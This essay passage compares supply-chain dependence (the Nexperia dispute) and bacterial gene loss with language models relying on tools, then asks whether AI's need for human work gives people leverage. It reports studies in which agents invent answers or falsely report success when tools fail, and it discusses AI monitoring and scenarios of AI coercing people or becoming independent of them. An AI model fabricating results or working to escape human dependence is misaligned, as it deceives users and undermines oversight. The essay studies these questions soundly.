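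In Japan, suppliers could not deliver because the disaster had damaged them, but in late 2025 carmakers ran short of chips from Nexperia, whose factories were intact. Nexperia is a Dutch maker of transistors and other simple chips, owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. Its factories in Hamburg and Manchester make wafers, the discs of silicon that carry many chips each, and plants in Asia then package and test the chips. One plant, in Dongguan, China, handled about 70% of all shipments, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026).

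In September 2025, the Dutch government used emergency powers to restrict Wingtech's control of Nexperia, citing poor governance and risks to Europe's chip supply. Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026) reports that in October an Amsterdam court suspended the man who controls Wingtech from his role as a Nexperia director and placed nearly all of Wingtech's voting rights in Nexperia under independent administration. China blocked Nexperia's exports from China.

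Honda was among the first carmakers to run short. It stopped production at its plant in Celaya, Mexico, on 28 October and reduced output elsewhere in North America, according to CDG News' *Honda trims profit outlook as tariffs and Nexperia fallout disrupt production* (2025). SemiMedia reports that Honda expected the chip shortage to cut its North American sales by about 110,000 vehicles and its operating profit by about 150 billion yen (roughly $1 billion) in the year to March 2026. Honda lowered its overall profit forecast by the same amount, but Reuters' *Honda cuts annual operating profit outlook on EV cost hit* also attributes the lower forecast to electric-vehicle costs and weak sales in Asia, so it is partly a coincidence that the forecast fell by the amount Honda expected to lose from the shortage.

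The Dutch government suspended its order in November, and China let exports resume, according to the news aggregator Particle News. But chips were still scarce, and in December Honda announced new stoppages at two plants in Japan and three in China, according to Jiji Press's *Honda to Cut Production in Japan, China due to Chip Shortage* (2025).

By then, Nexperia had split in two. The Chinese half could not get wafers from Hamburg or Manchester, and the Dutch half could not use the plants in China. The Chinese half began looking for other wafers in late 2025, and in July and August 2026 it was making trial batches with Chinese manufacturers. Its head told Yicai that by the end of the year its three main product lines would no longer need foreign suppliers. The new wafers are larger, and each yields more than twice as many chips, which allowed the Chinese half to cut some prices.

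In May 2026, Wingtech sued in China for 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) and the return of its control over Nexperia, and a Chinese court froze some of Nexperia's assets. In November, Nexperia filed a $2 billion claim in Amsterdam, alleging that Wingtech and others had built a rival supply chain in China. Wingtech rejects the claim, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026). The same month, the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to stop obstructing Nexperia and to withdraw claims it had filed in China, or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech said it would appeal and that the order had no force in China, Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026) reports.

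Honda was not part of this dispute and could not have ended it by paying more for chips. Williamson's safeguards bind a buyer and a supplier, but here governments and a supplier's owner interrupted the trade. The interruption also hurt the supplying side. Wingtech lost 623 million yuan in the first nine months of 2026, after a profit of 1.5 billion yuan in the same period a year earlier. Industry insiders told Yicai that competitors had probably taken some of the Chinese half's market share.

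### Where the parallel with gene loss breaks down

Like a microbe that loses a gene, a firm that outsources a function saves resources while others supply it, but may be unable to resume it quickly if supply fails. Because firms pay their suppliers, a supplier with more customers earns more and can expand, unlike the bacteria that fed vitamin B12 to a dependent alga. A shortage also raises prices, which attracts new suppliers.

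Suppliers can demand payment because they can refuse to deliver, which a bacterium with catalase cannot do. A chip factory can ship to one customer and not to another, and a government can stop it from shipping at all. Outsourcing therefore carries a risk that Black Queen dependence lacks, because the supply can stop even when the supplier can still produce.

Firms can also replace a supplier, although not always in time. An early version of the earthquake study reports that firms with trading partners in the disaster area tended to form new trading links. Nexperia's Chinese half needed most of a year to get new wafers into trial production. Elliott and colleagues cite research showing that firms struggle to switch suppliers even when they need to. They also describe how a fire at a Philips chip plant in March 2000 cut off essential parts for the phone maker Ericsson. Ericsson lost hundreds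 of millions of dollars in sales and later left the mobile phone business.

The last difference is that firms can plan for shortages. Natural selection cannot preserve a gene in case the neighbours die out next year, but a manager can keep stocks, pay for a second supplier or retain the staff to make a part again. These precautions cost money even in years without a shortage. Elliott and colleagues found that a network can settle at the tipping point even when every firm knows that a shock may come. All the firms might prefer a binding agreement to spend more on reliability, but without one, each relies on the others' spending.

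## Language models that rely on tools

The developer of a language model also has to decide which functions to build into the model and which to leave to other systems. A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It can work out 73 − 49 − 41 from what it has learned, or it can write a request to a calculator and continue once it has the result. Tool offloading means having the model call an external system for something it would otherwise do or remember itself. Tools include search engines, calculators, programs that run code, and other AI agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps).

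Whether the model loses an ability this way depends on its weights, or parameters, which are the numbers (often billions) that training adjusts and that store what the model has learned. A model may fail at arithmetic without a calculator for three reasons.

| What happened to the ability | Closest biological case | What could bring it back |
|---|---|---|
| Training never put it in | Algae, which never made vitamin B12 | New training |
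| The weights still hold it, but the model calls a tool instead | *E. coli* turning down its adenine genes | Making the model work without the tool |
| Distillation, pruning or further training removed it | Primates losing a working GULO gene | Retraining, or going back to saved weights |

Distillation trains a model on the output of another, usually larger one, and pruning deletes weights that seem to matter little.

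Some tools also do things that a model could not do alone. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* gives a formal proof that running code lets models solve problems they could not solve by writing a limited amount of text. A model that uses a tool for such a problem has not lost an ability by doing so.

### How much room facts take up

The possible saving is easiest to calculate for facts. One bit of information distinguishes two equally likely possibilities, so a fact with 100 equally likely values contains about 6.6 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimated from controlled experiments that models can store about two bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a billion facts of 50 bits each would occupy

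1,000,000,000 × 50 / 2 = 25 billion parameters

Later estimates are somewhat higher. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a figure of about 3.6 bits per parameter and gives a range of 2 to 4. At 3.6 bits, the same facts would take up about 14 billion parameters.

A standard language model uses all its parameters for every token it writes, so storing facts it rarely needs adds computation to every token. Some models use only part of their weights at a time, which reduces this extra computation. The potential saving from moving facts elsewhere can be proportionally much larger than the saving from losing a single gene. Losing catalase saved *Prochlorococcus* an estimated 0.2% of its iron, whereas if 25 billion of a model's 30 billion parameters held facts, moving those facts elsewhere could in principle shrink the model by five sixths.

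But common knowledge needs far less room. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model could store more knowledge than the English Wikipedia and textbooks combined contain. The saving therefore matters most for small models and for the enormous number of obscure facts.

### Looking facts up

Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, proved that memorising takes more parameters the more facts there are. If each of P parameters holds b bits, the model has at most 2^(bP) possible settings. Each setting gives one set of answers, so a model that can learn any possible set of facts needs at least as many settings as there are sets. It follows that

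P ≥ F × h / b

where F is the number of facts and h is the average number of bits in each. A model that looks facts up only has to turn a question into a query and copy the result, so it needs no extra parameters as the database grows.

To test this, the team trained tiny models on facts about invented people, each with a birthplace, birth date, address and occupation. They looked for the smallest model that could recall 95% of the facts, and found that each additional fact took about eight parameters. Since an average fact contained about 7.8 bits, these models stored about one bit per parameter, half of Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate. On this trend, memorising 10,000 facts would take about 87,000 parameters. For models with a database, the necessary size stopped growing at around 1,000 facts.

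With fewer facts than that, models memorised the answers even though they had a database, and did badly when the team gave them a new one. They came to rely on the database, and learned a general way of looking things up, only when there were too many facts to memorise easily.

Looking things up is also slower than recalling a memorised answer, because the model has to write a query and wait for the result each time. A firm that outsources a function is in a similar position, since it saves the cost of keeping the function but pays for each use.

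### With the database switched off

In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) tested their model without its database, which Houliston and colleagues did not do. They used a language model to pick out details in Wikipedia, such as Napoleon's date of birth, and stored 54.6 million of them in the database. They then inserted a lookup before each detail in the training text. Their model learned to write the lookups but was not trained to predict the details themselves, so training did little to make it memorise them.

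This model, which has 382 million parameters, scored 31.9% for factual accuracy when writing biographies. An ordinary model of the same size scored 14.0%, and Llama 2, an older model with 7 billion parameters, scored 34.0%. The new model came close to matching one about 18 times its size, though Llama 2 was trained on the wider web and the new model only on Wikipedia. With the database turned off, the new model's score fell to 12.8%.

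In *Co-LMLM*, Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the model retrieve any short piece of text by searching with its internal state instead of a written query. The table shows results for their 360-million-parameter model, which they trained on web text and connected to a database of about 240 million entries from Wikipedia. At two bits per parameter, the model itself could hold only about 14 million 50-bit facts.

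| Test (score in %) | Ordinary model | Model with database | Same model, database off |
|---|---|---|---|
| General trivia | 18.6 | 36.9 | 9.2 |
| Questions about obscure subjects | 18.9 | 50.6 | 17.3 |
| Difficult short questions | 1.3 | 21.7 | 0.5 |
| Completing factual statements | 50.5 | 54.5 | 33.3 |
| Accuracy of biographies | 11.9 | 33.3 | 16.2 |

The team switched the database off by blocking the marker that starts a lookup, so the model had to answer from its weights. It then did worse than the ordinary model on every test except biographies. This shows that the model depends on the database, but it hasn't lost the missing facts, because it never learned most of them in training. Models with a database did about as well as ordinary ones on general tests of language understanding.

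The facts still have to be stored somewhere. When Feldman and colleagues expanded the database to 2.2 billion entries, they had to compress its index further to fit it in memory. The database's operator also controls what the model can recall. Both teams made a model forget chosen facts by deleting entries, without harming its other abilities. They present this as an advantage because it makes private or outdated information easy to remove, but the operator could withhold useful facts the same way.

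### What further training removes

Most models in use today learned many facts and skills before anyone connected them to tools. Houliston and colleagues trained six such models, with 135 million to 8 billion parameters, either to memorise up to 50,000 new facts or to look them up in a database. Memorising made the models, especially the smaller ones, worse at choosing sensible endings for sentences. Learning to use the database hardly affected this ability and took fewer than 20 training steps once there were enough facts.

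In this experiment, offloading protected the models' other abilities. But training on tool use could be unstable, and the researchers stopped it early to prevent a loss of ability. Other results are mixed. *ToLeaP* (2025) warns that teaching models the format of particular tools may harm their general use of language, while *Feedback-Driven Tool-Use Improvements in Large Language Models via Automated Build Environments* (2025) reports a training method that preserved performance on six general tests.

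None of these general tests measures the skill that the tool replaces. Bohacek and Zhang (2026) tested that skill directly in *Improving Tool Internalization for Small Models*, a Stanford course project. They trained a model with 500 million parameters on puzzles in which it had to combine given numbers to reach a target. The model first learned from solutions in which a model 14 times its size often used a calculator. It then practised by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. During practice, one version never had a calculator, another always had one, and a third started with one that the researchers gradually withdrew over the first two thirds of practice.

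| Calculator during practice | Puzzles solved without it | Puzzles solved with it |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 36.8% | 48.4% |
| Always | 3.6% | 54.3% |
| Gradually withdrawn | 36.8% | 48.8% |

The version that always had a calculator did best with it and almost completely failed without it. Its failures seem to involve more than a loss of arithmetic. In one puzzle, it had to make 17 from 49, 41 and 73. It tried to send 73 − 49 − 41 to the missing calculator. That expression equals −17, so reversing the signs would have solved the puzzle. When no result came, it wrote about 130 more requests containing the number 17 until it ran out of space, and it never submitted an answer. About two thirds of all its attempts without the calculator included at least one request to the missing calculator.

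Unlike a cell that has silenced a gene, this model could not switch back when the supply stopped, although it probably still had some of the skill. The researchers could test how much remained by blocking calculator requests, as Feldman and colleagues blocked database lookups, and seeing whether the model then solved the puzzles itself.

The collapse also depended on the model having a strong habit of calling the calculator. In another set of runs, the model had learned from fewer than 900 solutions instead of about 5,000. All of them used the calculator, but they were too few to form the habit, and the model seldom called it afterwards. Practising with a calculator available did not make this model worse without it. These results come from one training run per version and only 50 puzzles, so the small differences mean little, but the fall from 36.8% to 3.6% is too large to explain by the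 choice of puzzles.

The initial lessons from the larger model may also have removed some skill. A version that skipped them and practised without a calculator solved 55.3% of the puzzles, compared with 36.8% for the version that had the lessons and then practised the same way. Bohacek and Zhang attribute the difference to forgetting. This is the closest case here to losing a gene, but one version that had the lessons was still improving when practice ended, so more practice might have recovered some of the skill.

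It is hard to tell whether further training has erased a fact or skill from a model or only made it inaccessible. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) suggests that facts models learned and later failed to recall were inaccessible rather than erased. The evidence is indirect, because it relies on the probability the model still assigns to one statement of each fact, and the researchers did not show that the answers could be recovered. Biologists can read a genome to see whether a gene is broken or just inactive, but there is no equally simple way to find a skill in a model's weights.

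### Calling tools without needing them

Models often call tools for tasks they can do themselves, which *SMART* (2025) calls "tool overuse". *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) compares the calls each model makes with the calls it needs. On arithmetic questions, Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, called a calculator unnecessarily in 38.2% of cases. In other situations models called tools too rarely, so a general preference for tools does not explain all the errors.

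*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) reports that when every available tool was irrelevant to the question, leading models still called a tool in 19.8% of cases, and open-source models in up to 37.5%. According to Bohacek and Zhang, the same work also found that calls kept increasing when training rewarded only correct final answers, even where the model could easily have answered without help. Such a reward does not penalize unnecessary calls as long as the answer is right.

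Telling a model to use fewer tools is a crude remedy. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that prompts discouraging tool use also reduced calls on hard tasks that needed them. Asking models to reason before acting sometimes did more harm. One 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.9% because it described tool calls without producing valid ones.

Using a tool can also make a model's reasoning worse, even when the tool works. The research lab Megagon describes a study in which tools raised the accuracy of final answers by up to 19.3 percentage points, but in direct comparisons, the reasoning of models without tools was judged better up to 41.5% more often. The models with tools tended to use a tool's output as a shortcut instead of properly justifying their answers. This does not show that they had lost the ability to reason well.

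Overusing tools saves a model no resources, whereas silencing a gene can save an organism some. A model that leaves an ability unused still has the same number of parameters and runs them for every token, and the unnecessary tool call adds more computation. The model could be smaller only if the developer removed the ability or never trained it in.

Some researchers are instead trying to make models less dependent on external resources. *TInR* (2026) trains knowledge about a large set of tools into a model's weights, so that the model relies less on reading their documentation. Bohacek and Zhang's gradual withdrawal of the calculator goes further, because the model learns a skill with the tool and then performs it without the tool.

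### When tools fail

A language model that fails to get a fact can make one up, unlike a bacterium, which stops growing when it runs out of an amino acid. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) tested agents on 30 tasks with eight tools, including files, a database and a web server. The researchers introduced nine kinds of fault and gave each task another route to the answer. Agents tended to admit failure when a tool refused a request outright, but they invented answers in up to 38% of cases when it returned only part of the data.

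Partial failure is more dangerous in one respect, because it can go unnoticed, as the weakness of the navy's lime juice did. The researchers also found that language models were unreliable at classifying how the agents had failed, but agreed closely when comparing an agent's answer with the correct one. Tests with known answers are therefore a better way to detect invented results.

Even simple refusals hurt an agent's performance when a task needs many tool calls. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) rejected 10% or 30% of agents' tool calls at random. Scores fell noticeably at 10% and further at 30%, especially on tasks with more missing information to fill in. If a task takes 20 calls and each has a 10% chance of failing, the chance that all of them work the first time is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so an agent that cannot recover from a failed call will rarely finish the task.

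Developers can train agents to recover when a tool fails. *PALADIN* (2025) notes that agents often get stuck or wrongly report success when this happens. It trains them on examples of recovery and lets them consult a collection of more than 55 past failures. This makes an agent better at retrying or finding another approach, but it does not supply a fact or skill that the model lacks.

Some failures take away the model as well as its tools. On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing capacity, took down the AI search service Perplexity, as its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, publicly said. When users cannot reach a model, they lose even the abilities stored in its weights. A second search tool would not help if it ran on the same system, just as a second bacterial supplier gives no protection against an antibiotic that kills both suppliers.

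### Where the analogy with gene loss stops

No published work appears to apply the Black Queen hypothesis to AI agents, so applying it here is an analogy. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) takes an ecological approach, but it is about a population threshold that collaboration creates, which is closer to the critical density of the two cross-feeding yeasts than to gene loss.

Relying on tools brings a real saving, at least for small models that look up facts, and a real dependence. A bacterium with catalase unavoidably helps its neighbours, but a calculator helps a model only if someone connects the two, and that person can disconnect them. Among bacteria, beneficiaries stop spreading when the help they depend on runs short. A calculator does not become scarcer as more models stop doing arithmetic, provided its operator adds enough capacity, so no similar shortage would stop more models from losing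 the ability.

Developers choose what to train, what to remove and which model to release. If they test models only with tools available, they may not notice that a skill has decayed, much as natural selection does not preserve a gene whose product is always in an organism's food. Unlike natural selection, developers can test models without tools and keep an ability for emergencies.

Developers can also keep an old model's weights and run it again if its replacement turns out to have lost something important, whereas an animal cannot go back to its ancestors' genome. But the old model lacks newer facts and may not work with newer tools. Customers who use a model over the internet usually do not have its weights, so they depend on the developer to keep it available.

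Agents can also divide work without losing any abilities. Several agents often run on the same model, with one writing code and another checking it. Their weights are identical, so either could do the other's job if given different instructions and tools. They are more like cells in one body, which carry the same genome but use different genes, than like bacteria that have each lost different genes.

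A closer test of the Black Queen hypothesis would give each agent its own small set of weights. Researchers could train the agents to compete on tasks, let them use one another's answers, and then test each one alone. The agents would resemble bacteria much more closely if some lost a skill that others still supplied, but the loss stopped before the last supplier disappeared. If every agent lost the skill and the group then failed, the result would be closer to the Prisoner's Dilemma that Zomorrodi and Segrè found in their model of amino acid exchange.

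## Whether AI's need for human work gives people lasting leverage

Language models depend on people far more than on calculators or databases. People build, power and repair the computers that models run on, and decide what the models may do. If AI systems can't do without this work, people might be able to insist on decent treatment or a share of the gains by threatening to stop. They could direct that threat at the companies and governments that run AI systems or, if AI systems ever pursue goals of their own, at the systems themselves.

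### What AI systems get from people

| What people supply | Who could withhold it | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | A few manufacturers and the governments that regulate them | New factories, perhaps run by robots |
| Electricity | Power companies and grid operators | Power stations at data centres, which also need staff |
| Construction and repairs | Builders and technicians at many sites | Robots |
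| Legal standing to own property and sign contracts | Legislatures and courts | A change in the law, or a person who signs for the AI |
| Bank, email and cloud accounts | The companies that provide them | Other providers |
| Judgement about what to do next | Researchers, engineers and reviewers | Better models |
| Permission to train or use a model | Managers, regulators and voters | Permission from another company or country |

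Organisations control most of what AI systems need from people, so the leverage often doesn't belong to workers or the public. A chip manufacturer that raises its prices, for example, doesn't have to share the proceeds with either group.

Cotra and Lee (2026), in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, debate when AI systems could maintain themselves and grow in number even if every human died. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Timothy Lee is a journalist who has written about robotics. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people, and would like someone to map the jobs they do. She thinks AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

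Lee's main reason is that robots break. A human body can work for decades and heals when cut, whereas a robot with a worn-out elbow motor has to go back to the factory. He expects machines to take over 95 to 99% of many jobs and people to keep the rest, such as crawling under buildings to connect cables. These people would have to be spread around the world, because someone has to be at the mine where a machine gets stuck. Workers also know much that isn't written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

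Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware, so progress in AI would also make existing robots more useful. She expects companies to train AI on the unwritten knowledge of chip workers because automating their jobs would be profitable.

The two disagree less about how fast robots could multiply. If factories made 10,000 humanoid robots a year and doubled their output annually, they would be making about 10 million a year after ten years, and total production would pass 100 million about three years later. That fits Lee's estimate of 10 to 20 years from a good prototype to 100 million or more robots. But he doubts that today's robots are good enough for the doubling to have begun.

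### Judgement and permission inside an AI company

AI is taking over some kinds of human judgement much faster than it is taking over repairs. In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published figures on its own research in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). "Led" means roughly that Claude did most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

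Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks from internal work records and messages into categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated each kind was. A model from the same family might misjudge Claude's contribution, so the rise since February is more informative than the exact percentage. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative to avoid helping rival developers.

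The 26% figure is a poor measure of how well the research would go without people. If Claude did its 26% instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the research would still take 74% as long as before. If people stopped working on it, it might never be finished.

Choosing what to try next is one task that might have kept people indispensable. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test of this at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's choice of next step matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

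Anthropic has also automated much of the checking. Its AI agents made over a billion decisions in August, and a monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000 before the agent could act. Another system flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those go to a person. People still set the rules and can change them, but they see very few of the individual decisions.

### Why dependence might protect people

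Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues (2023), in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, argue that AI is very unlikely to drive humans extinct because it needs them. They say one species drives another extinct by competing with it for resources, by hunting or over-consuming it, or by changing its environment. In their view, AI does not compete with people for resources, because people provide its energy, raw materials and chips. A superintelligent AI, one better than people at almost any mental task, would presumably recognize that it depends on people and preserve them, as people have reason to preserve the plants that produce their oxygen.

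To do without people, an AI would need fully automated mines, shipping, power stations, chip factories, data centres and internet cables, along with the supply chains that connect them. Richards and colleagues expect this to take a long time. Each major step would also give people a chance to intervene before the next.

This is a good argument that a rational AI would not kill everyone while it still needed them. But that need would protect people only while it lasted, and perhaps only as many of them as the AI needed. The comparison with plants also shows how weak this protection can be. People depend on plants for oxygen and still clear forests, and the plants have no control over which ones survive.

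The protection would weaken as AI came to need fewer people, even before it needed none. Cotra worries about the point at which AI needs only a few thousand or a few hundred people, because it might then find enough who could be coerced or were willing to help. Lee thinks AI could direct people through cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots could replace them. AI would still need those people, but it could replace each of them more easily than a worker who knows the job.

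### When being needed gives leverage

People who perform a necessary function have leverage only if they can withhold it, they are hard to replace, and enough of them can act together and bear the consequences. The bacteria that protect *Prochlorococcus* are often hard to replace, but they have no leverage over it because they cannot withhold that protection. A technician can refuse to repair a data centre, but has little leverage if another technician can quickly take over.

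Suppose a group of workers does something worth 100 a year to a company. If only they could do it, the company would pay up to 100. If a machine could do it for 80, the company would pay the workers at most 80, however much it needed the work done. The workers would accept no less than 5, because they could earn that elsewhere.

| Yearly cost of replacing the workers | Most the company would pay | Most the workers could gain above 5 |
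|---|---|---|
| No replacement exists | 100 | 95 |
| 80 | 80 | 75 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 |

When the replacement cost falls from 80 to 10, the most the workers can gain falls from 75 to 5. The function is still worth 100, so the company needs it as much as before.

Workers can regain some of this leverage for a while if replacing them takes time. If the machine costs 10 a year but takes six months to install, a strike would cost the company 50 in lost work and 5 for half a year of the machine, so it would pay up to 55 in the first year to avoid the strike. But the company could also install the machine in advance, and a threat to strike gives it a reason to do so. Using leverage can therefore make it end sooner, as when the Chinese half of Nexperia found new wafers after losing its European supply.

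Acting together is difficult because each striker loses pay, while those who keep working share in any gains. If 600 of 1,000 workers can keep a system running, a strike by 400 won't stop it. Workers in the many jobs that support AI also live in different countries and mostly don't know one another. A small group of specialists could organise more easily, but might bargain only for itself.

Permission differs from labour because better technology cannot replace it directly. A law that requires a person to approve certain decisions still applies even when an AI could make them better. But the law can become too expensive to maintain if companies can move to a country without one. If obeying the law costs a company 20 a year and moving costs 15 a year, the company has a reason to move. Countries could prevent this by all adopting the same law, but each would then have a reason to drop it to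 attract business.

### Bottlenecks and wages

Economists who think human work could keep its value often reason from bottlenecks. If a product needs 100 tasks and machines do 99 of them, improving the machines tenfold doesn't increase output unless people speed up the last task. The people who do that task become more valuable as everything else gets cheaper. Lee's view that robots will need people for the last few per cent implies the same.

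The bottlenecks that require human work may not last. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sketches a simple model, inspired by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which machines take over the remaining tasks within a fixed time. Wages rise at first, because the remaining human tasks become scarcer, but collapse before automation is complete. In that case, rising wages would be poor evidence that people had lasting leverage.

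Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, considers what happens once computers can do all economically valuable work. He calls work "bottleneck" if growth depends on it and "supplementary" if growth can continue without it. As computing power expands, the economy automates all the bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people. Total output then becomes a simple sum, which can be written as

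Y = a × Q + w × L

where Q is the amount of computing power, a is what each unit of it produces, L is the number of workers and w is what each worker adds. Wages settle at the value of the computing power needed to do a person's work. If that computing power could earn $20,000 a year doing something else, nobody would pay the person more than $20,000.

People's share of income shrinks even if their wages do not. Suppose workers and computing power each add 50 to output, so that workers get half the income. If computing power grows until it adds 9,950 and workers still add 50, their share falls to 0.5%. If everyone then stopped working, output would fall by only 0.5%. Kulveit and colleagues report that labour receives around 60% of national income in the United States, but if everyone stopped working today, far more than 60% of output would be lost because people still do the bottleneck work.

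Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, connect Restrepo's model to a more hopeful argument based on comparative advantage, the principle that also described which bacteria kept an antibiotic defence. It implies that even an AI better than people at everything might gain by trading with them. This gives people a reason to expect some work, but does not guarantee a living wage. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities more expensive.

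According to Fortune (2026), Restrepo suggests that much of today's work may never be automated because growth does not depend on it and computing power has more important uses. People might keep these jobs because the work matters so little to growth, but that would also give them little leverage. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) note in *Discussion* that Restrepo's predictions are for a world with abundant computing resources. Until computing is that abundant, shortages of chips or skilled people could keep some human work valuable.

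### States and companies that need fewer people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they could not function without human labour and thought. States, for example, need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which has given them reasons to educate their citizens and extend political rights. Soldiers and officials can also refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues do not assume that AI systems seek power or rebel.

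AI could weaken all these constraints without anyone intending it. A company that keeps people in charge may lose to a faster rival that doesn't, and states face similar pressure from other states. Strikes lose their force once AI can do the work. If a government then supports its citizens by taxing AI companies, they may live well, but they depend on a government that depends less on them. The paper calls it relative disempowerment when people stay well off but lose influence, and absolute disempowerment when they can no longer meet basic needs.

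*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) makes a similar argument from countries that get most of their revenue from oil or minerals. Educating the population adds little to that revenue, and many such states have neglected their people. Drago and Laine expect AI to give states a stronger incentive to do so because, unlike oil or minerals, it can replace soldiers and officials and does not run out.

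Drago and Laine acknowledge that the record of resource-rich states is mixed. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and one autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine cite research by Eibl and Hertog that attributes generous welfare in Oman and most Gulf monarchies to credible threats of revolt. Norway, a democracy, has an oil fund worth over $300,000 per citizen.

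These cases show that people can benefit from wealth they do not produce if they hold political power or can threaten those who hold it. Norway was already a stable democracy with an effective civil service when it found oil, and some countries that develop AI are starting from a similar position. Drago and Laine reply that few states are so well governed, and that surveillance and cheap drones could make revolt hopeless. They think democracy is probably necessary to avoid the outcome they fear, but not sufficient.

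Oil states can't settle the dispute, because even the most repressive still need people to staff their armies and ministries. No state has yet been able to govern without them, so nobody knows whether votes and laws would still constrain one that could. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If robotics stalled, people might keep their leverage for generations.

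Kulveit and colleagues also describe how people could start to lose leverage before AI can do their work. If students and employers expect AI to take over a job, they have less reason to invest in training for it. Fewer people can then do the job, which gives employers more reason to automate it. In the short run, though, a shortage of trained people could increase the leverage of those who remain.

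### Skills that people lose to AI

People can also come to depend on AI by losing skills it supplies. The best-known evidence concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Some hospitals use an AI system that marks suspected polyps, or growths, on the screen. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after, when the doctors were using it for other patients.

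*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later procedures.

The team did not assign procedures to AI at random, so the later patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, or the rate may have changed with the season. The association remained after adjustment for other factors, but the adjustment could not rule out every difference between the two periods. The review describes the finding as an early signal.

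Pedersen, Mori and colleagues found no such loss in a Norwegian trial of 13 doctors and 5,013 procedures (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again.

| | Polish study | Norwegian trial |
|---|---|---|
| Second test without AI | While doctors used AI for other patients | After AI was removed |
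| Finding counted | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Experienced doctors, before and after | 28.4%, 22.4% | 28.3%, 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors, before and after | Not included | 31.9%, 36.3% |

Neither change in the Norwegian trial was statistically significant. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that AI may weaken doctors' attention while they use it regularly, and that the effect may fade afterwards. In another study, doctors moved their eyes less when they had an AI system. If Pedersen and colleagues are right, the skill is more like a gene that *E. coli* has turned down than one it has lost.

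But the Norwegian system didn't help experienced doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it much. It did raise the detection rate of less experienced doctors, from 31.9% to 39.5%, but some of them did fewer than 30 procedures in the final phase. Three experienced doctors did better after the AI was removed and three did worse.

A lasting loss of skill would shift leverage towards the companies that supply AI. Suppose a detection system is worth 100 a year to a hospital, and going back to unaided doctors would cost 10 a year. If no rival offers a similar system, the supplier can charge up to 10. If the doctors' skills have decayed and the need to restore them raises that cost to 80, the supplier can charge up to 80. The hospital would also find it harder to stop using a system it no longer trusted.

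All 13 doctors in the Norwegian trial had done at least 100 colonoscopies before it began, so the trial does not show what happens to doctors who learn with AI from the start.
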